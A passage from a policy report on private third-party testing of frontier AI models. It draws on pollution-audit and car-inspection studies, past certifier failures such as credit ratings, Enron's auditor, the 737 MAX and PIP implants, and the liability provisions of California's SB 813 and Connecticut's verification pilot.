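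Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after the researchers accounted for the car's age, mileage, make and model and for the neighbourhood. Since only about 7 per cent of cars failed, one more competitor turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first competitor probably had about three times the average effect, and pass rates seemed to keep rising until the sixth. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

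A pass rate might be higher in a crowded area for innocent reasons, such as mechanics learning from their neighbours how to make better repairs. Several comparisons make leniency more likely:

- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when they had more neighbours.
- Competition had a much larger effect on cars built before 2001, for which the rules made it easier to get away with erasing fault codes.
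- New garages, which needed customers most, responded more strongly to competition.
- Competition had almost no effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

These comparisons fit the theory well, but the researchers warn that competition may not have caused the higher pass rates, because garages choose where to open.

The effect of each competitor may seem small, but each driver was a small customer. A testing firm that fails a frontier model might lose a large part of its income, compared with the few thousand dollars of repairs a garage might lose by failing one car, so the pressure to be lenient could be much stronger. But journalists and researchers will look more closely at a new frontier model than at someone's old car, which makes a lenient verdict riskier.

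In theory, competition does not always have this effect. Thanassoulis (2022) finds that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by moving into niches, or if misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. AI testers might meet both conditions. Schmidt expected them to specialise by risk, and passing a model that could help someone start an epidemic should trouble people more than passing a car that pollutes too much. However, specialising helps only if each niche has very few testers. In Larch's country, three firms test for cyberattacks, and they would all compete for the same clients.

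### Reputation, rivals and licences

Supporters of private testing can reply that a firm known for leniency would soon lose its customers, because nobody would trust its certificates. In related research, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat known for accuracy could charge more, and a plant that complies with the rules may want an auditor whom people believe. But this did not keep audits accurate under the old system, since plants with something to hide wanted lenient auditors.

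Reputation would work better if buyers could tell strict testers from lenient ones. If Larch sells its model to hospitals that accept certificates only from strict firms, it has a reason to hire one. That reason is weaker if Larch needs the certificate mainly to satisfy a law that treats all licensed firms' certificates alike. Hospitals also can't recognise a strict firm unless testers publish their methods and reasoning along with their verdicts. Duflo and colleagues think reputation is stronger in markets with only a few auditors, but they add that recent American experience suggests even very concentrated markets need oversight.

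Rival testers could help expose leniency, because they know what a proper test looks like. Suppose a cyber firm breaks through Larch's safeguards, loses the contract, and then sees a competitor certify the same model. The firm has strong evidence that something is wrong, but its contract may forbid it to say so. The agency could require an exception that lets testers report such cases to it confidentially. The agency would still have to investigate each report, since a firm that has lost a client has a reason to accuse the winner unfairly.

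Losing a licence is a severe penalty, but the threat deters leniency only if the agency checks for leniency. Gujarat could already strip auditors of their certification when the researchers found widespread false reporting. New York checked more thoroughly, carrying out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of garages in 2010, including at least one at every facility. It then revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Even so, pass rates rose with competition over a period that included 2010.

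An AI agency might hesitate to use this power. If it has licensed only two firms to test for biological risk, revoking one licence leaves every developer dependent on the other firm, which may not have enough staff to test all their models. If the firms expect the agency to impose the $40 million penalty in only half the cases it detects, the expected penalty after detection falls to $20 million, and leniency is profitable unless the chance of detection is above 25 per cent.

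### Changing who chooses and who pays

The most direct remedy is to stop developers from choosing their testers. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly, so there is little evidence on assigning auditors outside their experiment. They also tested assignment, back-checks, and fixed fees from a central fund only as a package.

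They argue that higher pay, checks on auditors' work and assignment by the regulator depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or give some of it back to the client. If someone checks their work but clients still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable. If the regulator assigns auditors but the fee is too low, they will still skip measurements. New York fixed the price of garage inspections but let drivers choose the garage, and garages competed on leniency instead of price.

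Two less rigorous comparisons suggest that checks and bonuses each made auditors in Gujarat more accurate. Reported pollution in the reformed system jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, as one would expect if auditors had become more truthful. Late in the experiment, auditors under the old system also became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants. The researchers didn't randomise either comparison, so something else might explain the results.

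Random assignment could work with as few as two testers. If a coin toss decides which biology firm tests Larch's next model, neither firm gets more work by being lenient this time. If only one firm is competent, random assignment is impossible, but Larch also can't switch to a more lenient tester. The greater difficulty is that testers need developers' cooperation as well as their contracts. A developer could answer an assigned tester's questions slowly and give it as little access as possible. An agency that assigns testers therefore also has to guarantee their access and time.

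A fixed fee from a common fund, as Kalkar and colleagues and Anthropic have suggested, would stop a developer from withholding payment after a bad report. But the fee would be hard to set. In Gujarat, the researchers could base it on the regulator's standard charges for taking samples. The cost of testing a frontier model depends on how hard the tester tries, and a firm on a flat fee keeps whatever it doesn't spend. The fund would also depend on a few companies. If Larch contributed a third of the money, its complaints about a strict tester might influence whoever ran the fund.

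Back-checks would limit both problems, and in one respect they are better suited to AI than to pollution. A factory's emissions may change in the ten days before a second reading, but a developer can save the exact version of the model that the first firm tested. Checkers could also reread the first firm's records to see how hard it tried.

However, the agency would have few cases from which to judge each firm. If a tester examines six models a year and the agency back-checks 20 per cent of them, it will check about one. The agency would probably have to check most or all of them, which could nearly double the cost. A 20 per cent rate would also leave leniency slightly profitable in the earlier example. If the second team has a 60 per cent chance of finding a weakness that the first firm ignored, the overall chance of detection is only 12 per cent.

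The agency also needs someone to do the checking. In Gujarat, colleges that never audited the plants in the study did this. In AI, the only people with the skills to do it may work for a competing tester, a developer or the government. Two competing testers that regularly checked each other might learn to go easy on each other. If their results differed, one might have been lenient, or they might have used different methods. The accuracy bonus would be even harder to copy, because it requires a second result reliable enough to treat as the truth.

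Rotation, which makes a client change auditors after a set time, has weaker support. Auditors in Gujarat misreported on a large scale even though a three-year limit was already in force. An auditor that has to leave one plant still wants other plants to hire it. A new auditor may discover what the last one ignored, but with only two biology testers, Larch would alternate between them, and each would have to spend time relearning Larch's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

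A regulator could also ban testers from doing other business with the companies they test. American laws passed after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and the 2008 financial crisis restrict such business for auditors and rating agencies. Neither the Gujarat experiment nor the New York study tested a ban, but the New York study shows why one might be needed. The garages made little from the tests and were lenient mainly to keep the repair work. Random assignment would not remove that kind of motive. If an agency assigned Faculty to test Anthropic's next model and paid its fee from a common fund, Faculty's owner, Accenture, would still have its partnership with Anthropic to protect.

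A strict ban would exclude some of the few organisations able to do the work. It might also have to cover jobs, because a tester who hopes to work for Larch next year has a reason not to embarrass it now. Making testers wait two years before joining any frontier developer would remove much of that temptation, but would also make testing a less attractive career for researchers whose skills the developers want. AI Frontiers favours relying on insurers instead, because they would lose their own money if they underestimated a developer's risk.

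## What happened when other industries relied on private certifiers?

Gujarat's pollution auditors and New York's garages did small, routine jobs. Private certifiers have also vouched for mortgage securities, company accounts, airliners, breast implants and electrical goods. In the first four cases, they missed or kept quiet about faults that ruined investors or injured or killed people. The cases differ in who chose the certifier, who paid it, who supervised it and who could sue it. Five cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but they rule out some simple explanations.

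### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. John Moody began rating railroad bonds in 1909, and investors paid to see the ratings. In 1970 the agencies started charging bond issuers instead, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee.

Because of new regulations, bond issuers increasingly needed a rating whether or not investors trusted it. In the 1930s regulators began to bar banks from buying bonds that the agencies rated as speculative. In 1973 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied the reserves that brokers must hold to ratings from a few agencies it recognised, and many other financial rules then used ratings in a similar way.

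*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the early version of Hadfield and Clark's paper, says that the SEC did not supervise the credit rating agencies it recognised and shielded them from lawsuits by people who relied on their ratings. Courts also accepted the agencies' argument that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. In 2006 Congress gave the SEC more power over the agencies but forbade it to regulate their methods.

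The credit rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. Banks made these securities by pooling home loans and selling claims on the repayments. The claims that got paid first could earn the top rating, AAA, even if many of the borrowers were likely to default. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis* reports that both agencies knew in 2006 that many risky borrowers were falling behind, but kept giving investment-grade ratings for another six months. In July 2007 they began mass downgrades, eventually cutting most of the AAA ratings to junk.

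Senate investigators concluded that accurate ratings would have slowed the market and reduced the credit rating agencies' profits. The official commission on the financial crisis called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", though four of its ten members dissented from its report, according to Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*.

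Issuers also paid the credit rating agencies to rate ordinary corporate bonds, and those ratings proved far more reliable than the ones on mortgage securities, so issuer payment can't fully explain the agencies' failures. Corporate bonds had decades of default records, and most companies issued them only occasionally. A few large banks, by contrast, brought the agencies a stream of complicated mortgage deals and could take the next one to a competitor.

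Mary Schapiro told senators in January 2009, shortly before becoming head of the SEC, that payment of rating agencies by issuers was "really at the heart of the conflict problem", according to Demos' *Reforming the Rating Agencies*. But the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 did little about it, Insurance Journal (2011) reports. The Act created an SEC office that reviews every recognised agency at least once a year, but the office can't bring cases itself and doesn't name the agencies it catches breaking the rules. The Act also ended the agencies' protection from investors' lawsuits, but the SEC then in effect restored it.

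Reputation has not been much of a substitute. After errors forced S&P to withdraw some ratings, it recovered by rating more generously than its competitors, according to research by Baghai and Becker that *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* cites.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

American companies that sell shares to the public must have an outside auditor check their accounts. The energy company Enron chose and paid Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Early in 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client despite the risk. They noted that Enron's fees might reach $100 million a year and decided to keep it.

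Enron provided well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm hardly depended on it, but Andersen's partners in Houston did. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. An AI testing firm could likewise have many clients and still have a team whose careers depend on one developer.

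Enron had used partnerships run by its finance chief to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In November 2001 it cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost $600 million, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. No government body routinely inspected the audits done by Andersen, Enron's auditor. The big accounting firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte's review of Andersen, released within weeks of the bankruptcy, was favourable.

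Unlike the rating agencies, Andersen had always faced lawsuits from investors, but they had not made it careful. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed. With only four big firms left, the government had more reason to avoid destroying another. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors accepted $456 million and did not put the firm on trial.

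Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the SEC's authority. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the others at least every three years, and it must publish a report each time. The Act also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A committee of the company's independent directors now chooses the auditor, though the company still pays for the audit.

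### Did the reform improve audits?

The PCAOB's main measure is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor approved the accounts without enough evidence. For the four largest firms, the rate was 12 per cent in 2020 and 26 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). It then fell to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. Across all inspected firms, the rate rose from 29 per cent in 2020 to 46 per cent in 2023, then fell to 39 per cent in 2024, according to Ho's *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (2025).

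These figures make auditing look worse than it is, because the PCAOB mostly picks risky audits and a company's accounts may be accurate even if the audit was poor. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, reports that only one of the 312 audits inspected at six large firms in 2025 involved a company that had to correct its accounts. Still, two decades after Enron, inspectors found that the biggest firms had signed off on about a quarter of the inspected audits without enough evidence.

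The fall in the deficiency rate to 8 per cent may not mean that audits improved. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that continuing the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14 to 17 per cent, and that chance alone would produce a one-year fall this large about once in 14,000 times. At Ernst & Young, inspectors found deficiencies in 18 of 64 audits in 2024 and 3 of 64 in 2025. In the meantime, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget.

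The CLS Blue Sky Blog article suggests that the board dropped findings after the firms complained, but acknowledges that this is speculation because the law keeps the process secret. Inspectors still found fault with two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, which had deficiency rates of 34 and 33 per cent in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. But an overseer under political pressure might well be hardest on the firms with the least influence. The public can't tell whether the auditors improved or the inspectors became more lenient, and an agency that retested a sample of AI testers' work could leave the same doubt.

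Audit firms have also cheated their inspectors. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former PCAOB employees, one of whom hoped for a job at KPMG, gave the firm secret lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reworked some of the files. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Even with the leak, its deficiency rate for 2017 was 50 per cent, according to Compliance Week. The case shows why a tester must not learn in advance which cases the agency will check.

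Academic research is better evidence of whether inspection helps, because it doesn't rely on the inspectors' own scores. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom the PCAOB couldn't inspect because foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in. Compared with those auditors, the ones it could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that refused access may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment, but it suggests that public inspection made auditors more careful even though their clients still paid them.

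### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they reported to it, although the manufacturer paid them. Under a system introduced in the mid-2000s, the manufacturer selects and manages them.

The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, and killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote in 2020, describes what Boeing's authorised representatives knew beforehand:

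- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Four representatives knew that Boeing had this evidence, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 a representative agreed with a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid closer certification and extra pilot training.
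- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, both of which later contributed to the crashes. The FAA did not hear about it from him.

The House Transportation Committee notes that not all of this broke FAA rules. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

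The FAA was poorly placed to notice problems. In 2015, government investigators found that one FAA inspector oversaw almost 400 people doing work on the agency's behalf at manufacturers and had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year. The FAA's formula for deciding how many inspectors it needed left out its Boeing office. An investigation in 2012 had also confirmed complaints that FAA managers overrode staff who tried to hold Boeing to account.

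Boeing did face legal liability. In 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, mostly as compensation to airlines and victims' families. But the settlement came after the fatal crashes, whereas Boeing had been under daily pressure to finish the 737 MAX on time.

An expert committee that reviewed delegation after the 737 MAX crashes called the process effective and opposed dismantling it, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. American airlines had an excellent safety record under the same system, so letting manufacturers' staff do some of the checking doesn't always lead to disaster. Delegation is riskier when a product has a new feature that the public agency doesn't understand, because only the company's staff know what to worry about.

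### PIP breast implants

European countries license private companies, called notified bodies, to certify medical devices. A manufacturer can choose a notified body in any member state and pays it directly. In the 1990s a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to assess how it designed and made breast implants. PIP then filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel.

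TÜV Rheinland's staff visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always after giving notice. They never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants themselves. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that his employees hid the evidence before each visit. An auditor who had compared purchases of approved gel with the number of implants sold could have caught him.

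French officials inspected the factory in March 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing, and found the unapproved silicone. By then hundreds of thousands of women in dozens of countries had PIP implants. Inspectors from a public agency, the US Food and Drug Administration, had reported a series of manufacturing faults at PIP in 2000, when the company was trying to sell its saltwater-filled implants in the United States.

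Patients sued TÜV Rheinland, with different results in Germany and France. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They did have to act if there was evidence that a device might not meet the rules. Germany's highest civil court then rejected a patient's claim, while a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

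In 2013 the European Union told notified bodies, which certify medical devices, to make unannounced visits and test samples, and it sent joint teams from several countries to assess them. It then adopted a stricter law that required every notified body to qualify again. By 2023 so few had qualified that the EU postponed its deadlines to keep hospitals from losing access to devices. An AI agency that quickly raised its standards for testers could also run short of them.

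### Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) had a better start because its first funders were fire insurers, who would have to pay for burnt buildings if its tests were too lenient. The insurers sent William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. In 1894 he opened a small laboratory with their support to test electrical products.

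UL wrote standards for products and let manufacturers put its mark on those that passed. Manufacturers later took over the cost, so UL, like the rating agencies, was paid by the companies it evaluated. But insurers and city building inspectors still decided whether to rely on its mark. UL also visits factories without warning to check that the goods on the production line match the sample it tested, which TÜV Rheinland didn't do at PIP.

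UL's competition came late, after the US government began a programme in 1988 to recognise private laboratories that test workplace equipment. About twenty laboratories now take part. They often test to standards that UL wrote, so a manufacturer gains less by shopping around than a bank did with mortgage ratings. For example, if a standard gives the temperature that a cable must withstand, two competent laboratories should get much the same result.

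UL has made serious mistakes. In 1980 the owner of Federal Pacific Electric, which made circuit breakers for millions of homes, disclosed that the company had obtained UL's approval through deception. No experiment has measured how many fires UL prevented, and its effect is hard to separate from improvements in wiring, building codes and fire services over the same period. But UL has kept the trust of people who had good reason to notice if its mark were meaningless.

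### Was weak government oversight to blame?

| Certifier | Who chose it | Who paid | Who supervised it | Who could hold it liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating agencies before 2008 | The issuer | The issuer | The SEC, with no power over methods | Almost nobody |
| Arthur Andersen | Enron | Enron | Mainly other accounting firms | Investors and government |
| Large auditors since 2002 | Independent directors | The audited company | The PCAOB | Investors and government |
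| Boeing's representatives | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA | Boeing, their employer, bore most of the liability |
| TÜV Rheinland | PIP | PIP | German authorities | Patients, depending on the country |
| UL | The manufacturer | Insurers, then manufacturers | Insurers; since 1988 also the US government | People harmed by careless tests, in some cases |

Hadfield and Clark use two of these cases to answer the objection that private regulators will simply serve their clients. They argue that the ratings failed because the government had shielded the agencies from liability and did not formally oversee them, and that the 737 MAX failed because the FAA's oversight was badly underfunded.

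Andersen's failure fits this explanation well, since no public body was inspecting its audits, and Lamoreaux's research suggests that inspection helped later. The other cases fit it less well. More money would not have stopped FAA managers from overruling their own engineers. Even with full power over rating methods, the SEC might have approved the mortgage models, because many public officials shared the agencies' belief that house prices would not fall nationwide. TÜV Rheinland had a public supervisor, but the rules didn't clearly require the checks that would have exposed PIP. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that an overseer can weaken within two years of a change of government.

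UL is a counterexample, because it did well for most of a century with little government supervision. Insurers did much of the job that Hadfield and Clark give to government. They relied on UL's verdicts, could see when those verdicts were wrong, and lost money when that happened. So the cases support the broader claim that a certifier needs a strong and competent overseer that suffers when the certifier makes mistakes. Government can fill that role, but officials don't lose money in a disaster as an insurer does, so they need some other reason to be strict. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model can't make up for a lack of political will.

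### How far the comparison with AI goes

Testing frontier AI is more like rating mortgage securities than certifying toasters. A few large clients account for most of the work, the product is hard to assess, and some developers will want a certificate mainly because the law requires one. A developer's own staff, like Boeing's representatives, also know about dangers that an outsider wouldn't think to look for.

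*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, nearly all of them American. It finds that public bodies do more of the auditing themselves when possible harm to outsiders is great, risks are uncertain, information is sensitive and checking is expensive. In aviation, government helps to design the tests, gather the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and government checks the auditors. Frontier AI seems closer to aviation on all four points. But the study doesn't show which division of work is safest, and even with government's heavy involvement in aviation, most of the checking of the 737 MAX was left to Boeing.

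AI testers have a harder job in several ways than any of these certifiers did. Auditors had accounting rules, and UL could specify a temperature in its standards, but AI testers have no agreed threshold for how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

AI products also change much faster than aircraft. Boeing took more than five years to develop the 737 MAX, and the FAA still lost track of one of the plane's programs, MCAS. In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the plane's tail about four times as far in a single movement, and key FAA staff who had reviewed the earlier version didn't know. If Larch, the hypothetical developer, updates its model every two months, its testers could face a change like that several times a year.

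The largest difference between AI and these industries is how people learn from mistakes. Electrical fires were common, so insurers could see within a few years which products were dangerous, and UL could correct its standards. AI has little record of losses to learn from, and its worst failures may be both rare and enormous. A regulator grounded the 737 MAX after two crashes, but a model that helped someone start an epidemic might do most of its harm the first time. Both problems also make it harder for insurers to do for AI what they did for electricity.

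Private certification has worked best under the following conditions, few of which frontier AI meets:

| Condition | Where it was met | Where it was missing | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who would pay for a failure relies on the certificate | UL, through fire insurers | Mortgage ratings, which many buyers needed to satisfy the law | Mostly missing |
| An overseer rechecks the certifier's work and can punish it | Auditing since 2002 | Ratings before 2008; Andersen | Mostly missing |
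| The certifier examines the product itself, without warning | UL's factory visits | TÜV Rheinland at PIP | Possible where a tester has standing access, as METR has at Anthropic |
| A written test gives competent certifiers the same answer | Most electrical goods | Mortgage securities | Missing for the main dangers |
| Significant changes lead to a new review | UL's checks against the tested sample | MCAS | Difficult, because models change so often |
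| Failures are frequent and small enough to learn from | Electrical fires | Aircraft crashes; the 2008 crisis | Missing for catastrophes |
| The regulator can afford to lose a bad certifier | Electrical testing, with about twenty laboratories | Ratings; auditing since Andersen's collapse | Missing where only one or two firms can do the work |

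## Should a certificate protect a developer in court?

Fire insurers wanted UL's mark to be reliable because they paid for fire damage. When an AI model harms someone, the developer is the company most likely to pay, if the victim sues and wins. Some voluntary schemes would reduce the risk of liability for developers that agree to certification. Both Ball's plan and the first version of California's SB 813 included such a liability shield.

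Protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to hire a tester when no law requires it. It also removes a reason to be careful, so it makes the public safer only if certification prevents more harm than the fear of lawsuits did.

### One lawsuit under different rules

Suppose a criminal uses Larch's model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital has to postpone an operation, and the delay leaves the patient permanently disabled. She sues Larch for $5 million. Her lawyers obtain an email that an engineer sent Larch's managers a week before the release, warning them about a simple trick that got past the safeguards. The managers released the model anyway. Larch holds a valid certificate from its cyber testing firm.

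Her claim is a tort, a civil wrong for which a court can award compensation. The usual tort claim after an accident is negligence, so she must prove that Larch failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. Causation may be difficult to prove because a criminal attacked the hospital, but the email is strong evidence that Larch failed to take reasonable care. Larch can show the jury its certificate, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

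If the law instead gives certified developers immunity, the court dismisses her case without considering whether Larch was careful, and the jury never sees the email.

An affirmative defence has nearly the same effect. It is a fact that defeats a claim even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true, but the defendant has to prove it. If Larch proves that its certificate was valid on the day of the injury, it wins. The email helps the patient only if the law makes an exception for that kind of misconduct.

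Under a rebuttable presumption of due care, the court assumes that Larch was careful until the patient produces evidence that it wasn't. If any credible evidence is enough, the email ends the presumption and the case continues as an ordinary negligence trial. The patient had to prove carelessness anyway, so a presumption this weak gives Larch little protection. A legislature could make it much stronger, for example by requiring clear and convincing evidence of carelessness.

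Under the mildest rule, the certificate counts only as relevant evidence. The jury sees both the certificate and the email, much as it would with no special rule.

### How California's bill lost its shield

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 moved from near the top of this scale to the bottom in 18 months.

| Version | Who would approve the private bodies | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Attorney General | An affirmative defence, except for intentional misconduct |
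| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The Attorney General, under new conflict-of-interest rules | A rebuttable presumption that the developer took due care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No defence or presumption |
| Amendments agreed in July 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Signed in September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

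The first version of California's SB 813 called the private bodies multistakeholder regulatory organisations. An applicant would submit a plan for judging whether developers took "heightened care", and the Attorney General would assess the plan but could not change it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis written for an April hearing, called the legal protection that came with certification "near total immunity". The protection covered anyone sued over a certified model, including companies that had bought the model.

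The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the developer, because neither had meant to kill anyone. Larch would have won for the same reason. The email shows that its managers were careless, perhaps reckless, but not that they wanted to hurt a patient.

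In response, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that protected only the developer. It was the weak kind of presumption, which a plaintiff could overcome with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the next major version of the bill, which put a state commission in charge, dropped the presumption too.

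By June 2026 the commission's job was to write two sets of standards, one for complying with the law and a stricter one for companies that wanted to show they did more. IVOs would check models against the stricter set. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and the other fields that use AI. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records this objection and the July amendment that introduced the rule on evidence. Legislators then also removed the commission from the bill.

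SB 813 passed in amended form, without its liability shield, though some accounts from August 2026 describe the bill itself as having failed. The Senate approved the final text 37 to 0 on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

### What the California law says

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating IVOs. The agency must publish what applicants have to submit and the criteria for choosing among them, and develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. The deadline is for the rules, so the first designations may come later. An IVO's first annual report is due no sooner than a year after its designation, so the legislature may not receive one until 2029.

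Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency considers existing standards when it sets its criteria for testers, but it does not have to decide how safe a model should be, so two IVOs could hold models to different levels of safety. In Fathom's model legislation, by contrast, government sets the outcomes.

The law lets an IVO charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This rules out the practice the former head of Moody's described, in which a bank paid only if it liked the rating. But Larch could still punish a strict tester by hiring a different one next time.

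An IVO must summarise its methods and disclose changes in its governance and funding in its annual report, but it does not have to say how many models it assessed or how many passed. The agency does not have to repeat any of the IVO's tests. It can remove an IVO for conflicts of interest, poor records or conduct that casts doubt on its competence, but it may struggle to detect leniency from a summary of methods.

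No developer has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of the system under a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The auditor does not have to be an IVO, which makes this rule less useful to IVOs. Larch might get the same benefit from a cheaper auditor that followed the same standard. The law is also vague about which standards count, since it mentions identifying standards mainly as a step in choosing testers.

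The rule could even help the patient, since it refers to an audit having taken place, whether or not the model passed. If Larch's auditor had warned about the trick described in the engineer's email, the patient's lawyers would want the jury to read the audit report, because it would show that the managers had been warned twice.

### The register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The Senate Judiciary Committee described a 2025 version in which auditors would enrol with the state and could then carry out audits required by other California laws. Registration is therefore broader than designation as an IVO, which also requires demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks.

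California had not enacted any requirement for an independent AI audit when the Assembly committee wrote its analysis in July 2026. Legislators had removed such a requirement from early drafts of several bills, including SB 53, the 2025 law that makes large developers publish frontier AI frameworks. The committee suspected that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit and by what standards. It relied on a letter in which the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent".

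If the committee is right, a register and a list of IVOs could make it easier to enact an audit requirement later. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, similarly told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. But the industry letter opposed AB 1405, a bill that would have supplied some of the missing rules. Companies that dislike audits may raise another objection once the auditors exist.

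### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut enacted two versions of its pilot within a week. Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law on 27 May 2026, according to Davis Polk's *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI legislation addressing multiple AI applications and use cases* (2026). Under the first version of the pilot, a section of that law (Connecticut General Assembly, *Public Act No. 26-15*, 2026), each tester would sign a memorandum of understanding with the state. A second law, which Lamont signed on 2 June according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026), repealed that section and replaced it with a similar one that doesn't mention a memorandum.

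Fathom pointed to the overwhelming vote for the second bill. But the vote is weak evidence of support for the pilot, because the bill ran to more than 150 pages and also covered baby food, event tickets and cannabis.

The pilot under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. Each applicant names the harms it will guard against, proposes an acceptable level of risk for each, and explains how it will measure whether a model stays within that level. The testers therefore propose the safety standards and the state decides whether to approve the testers, although Fathom says that the state sets the standards.

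Connecticut's requirements for testers are stricter than California's in some ways. Testers must reassess a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use. The department can also remove a tester if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the tester was supposed to guard against, and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the tester's methods. But the act provides no dedicated money for the pilot, which the department must run "within available appropriations".

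A developer can offer a verification as evidence in court only when a private party sues for personal injury or property damage, and only if the case concerns a risk that the state approved that tester to assess. Larch could offer a cyber verification in its defense against the patient, but the court could not admit it if the Attorney General sued over the same break-in.

An April 2026 draft of the bill included a "safe harbor program" that would have protected participants from claims under the state's data privacy and unfair trade laws if they followed the program's guidelines, according to OLR (2026), the legislature's research office. In the version that became law, a certificate offers no protection when the state enforces those laws.

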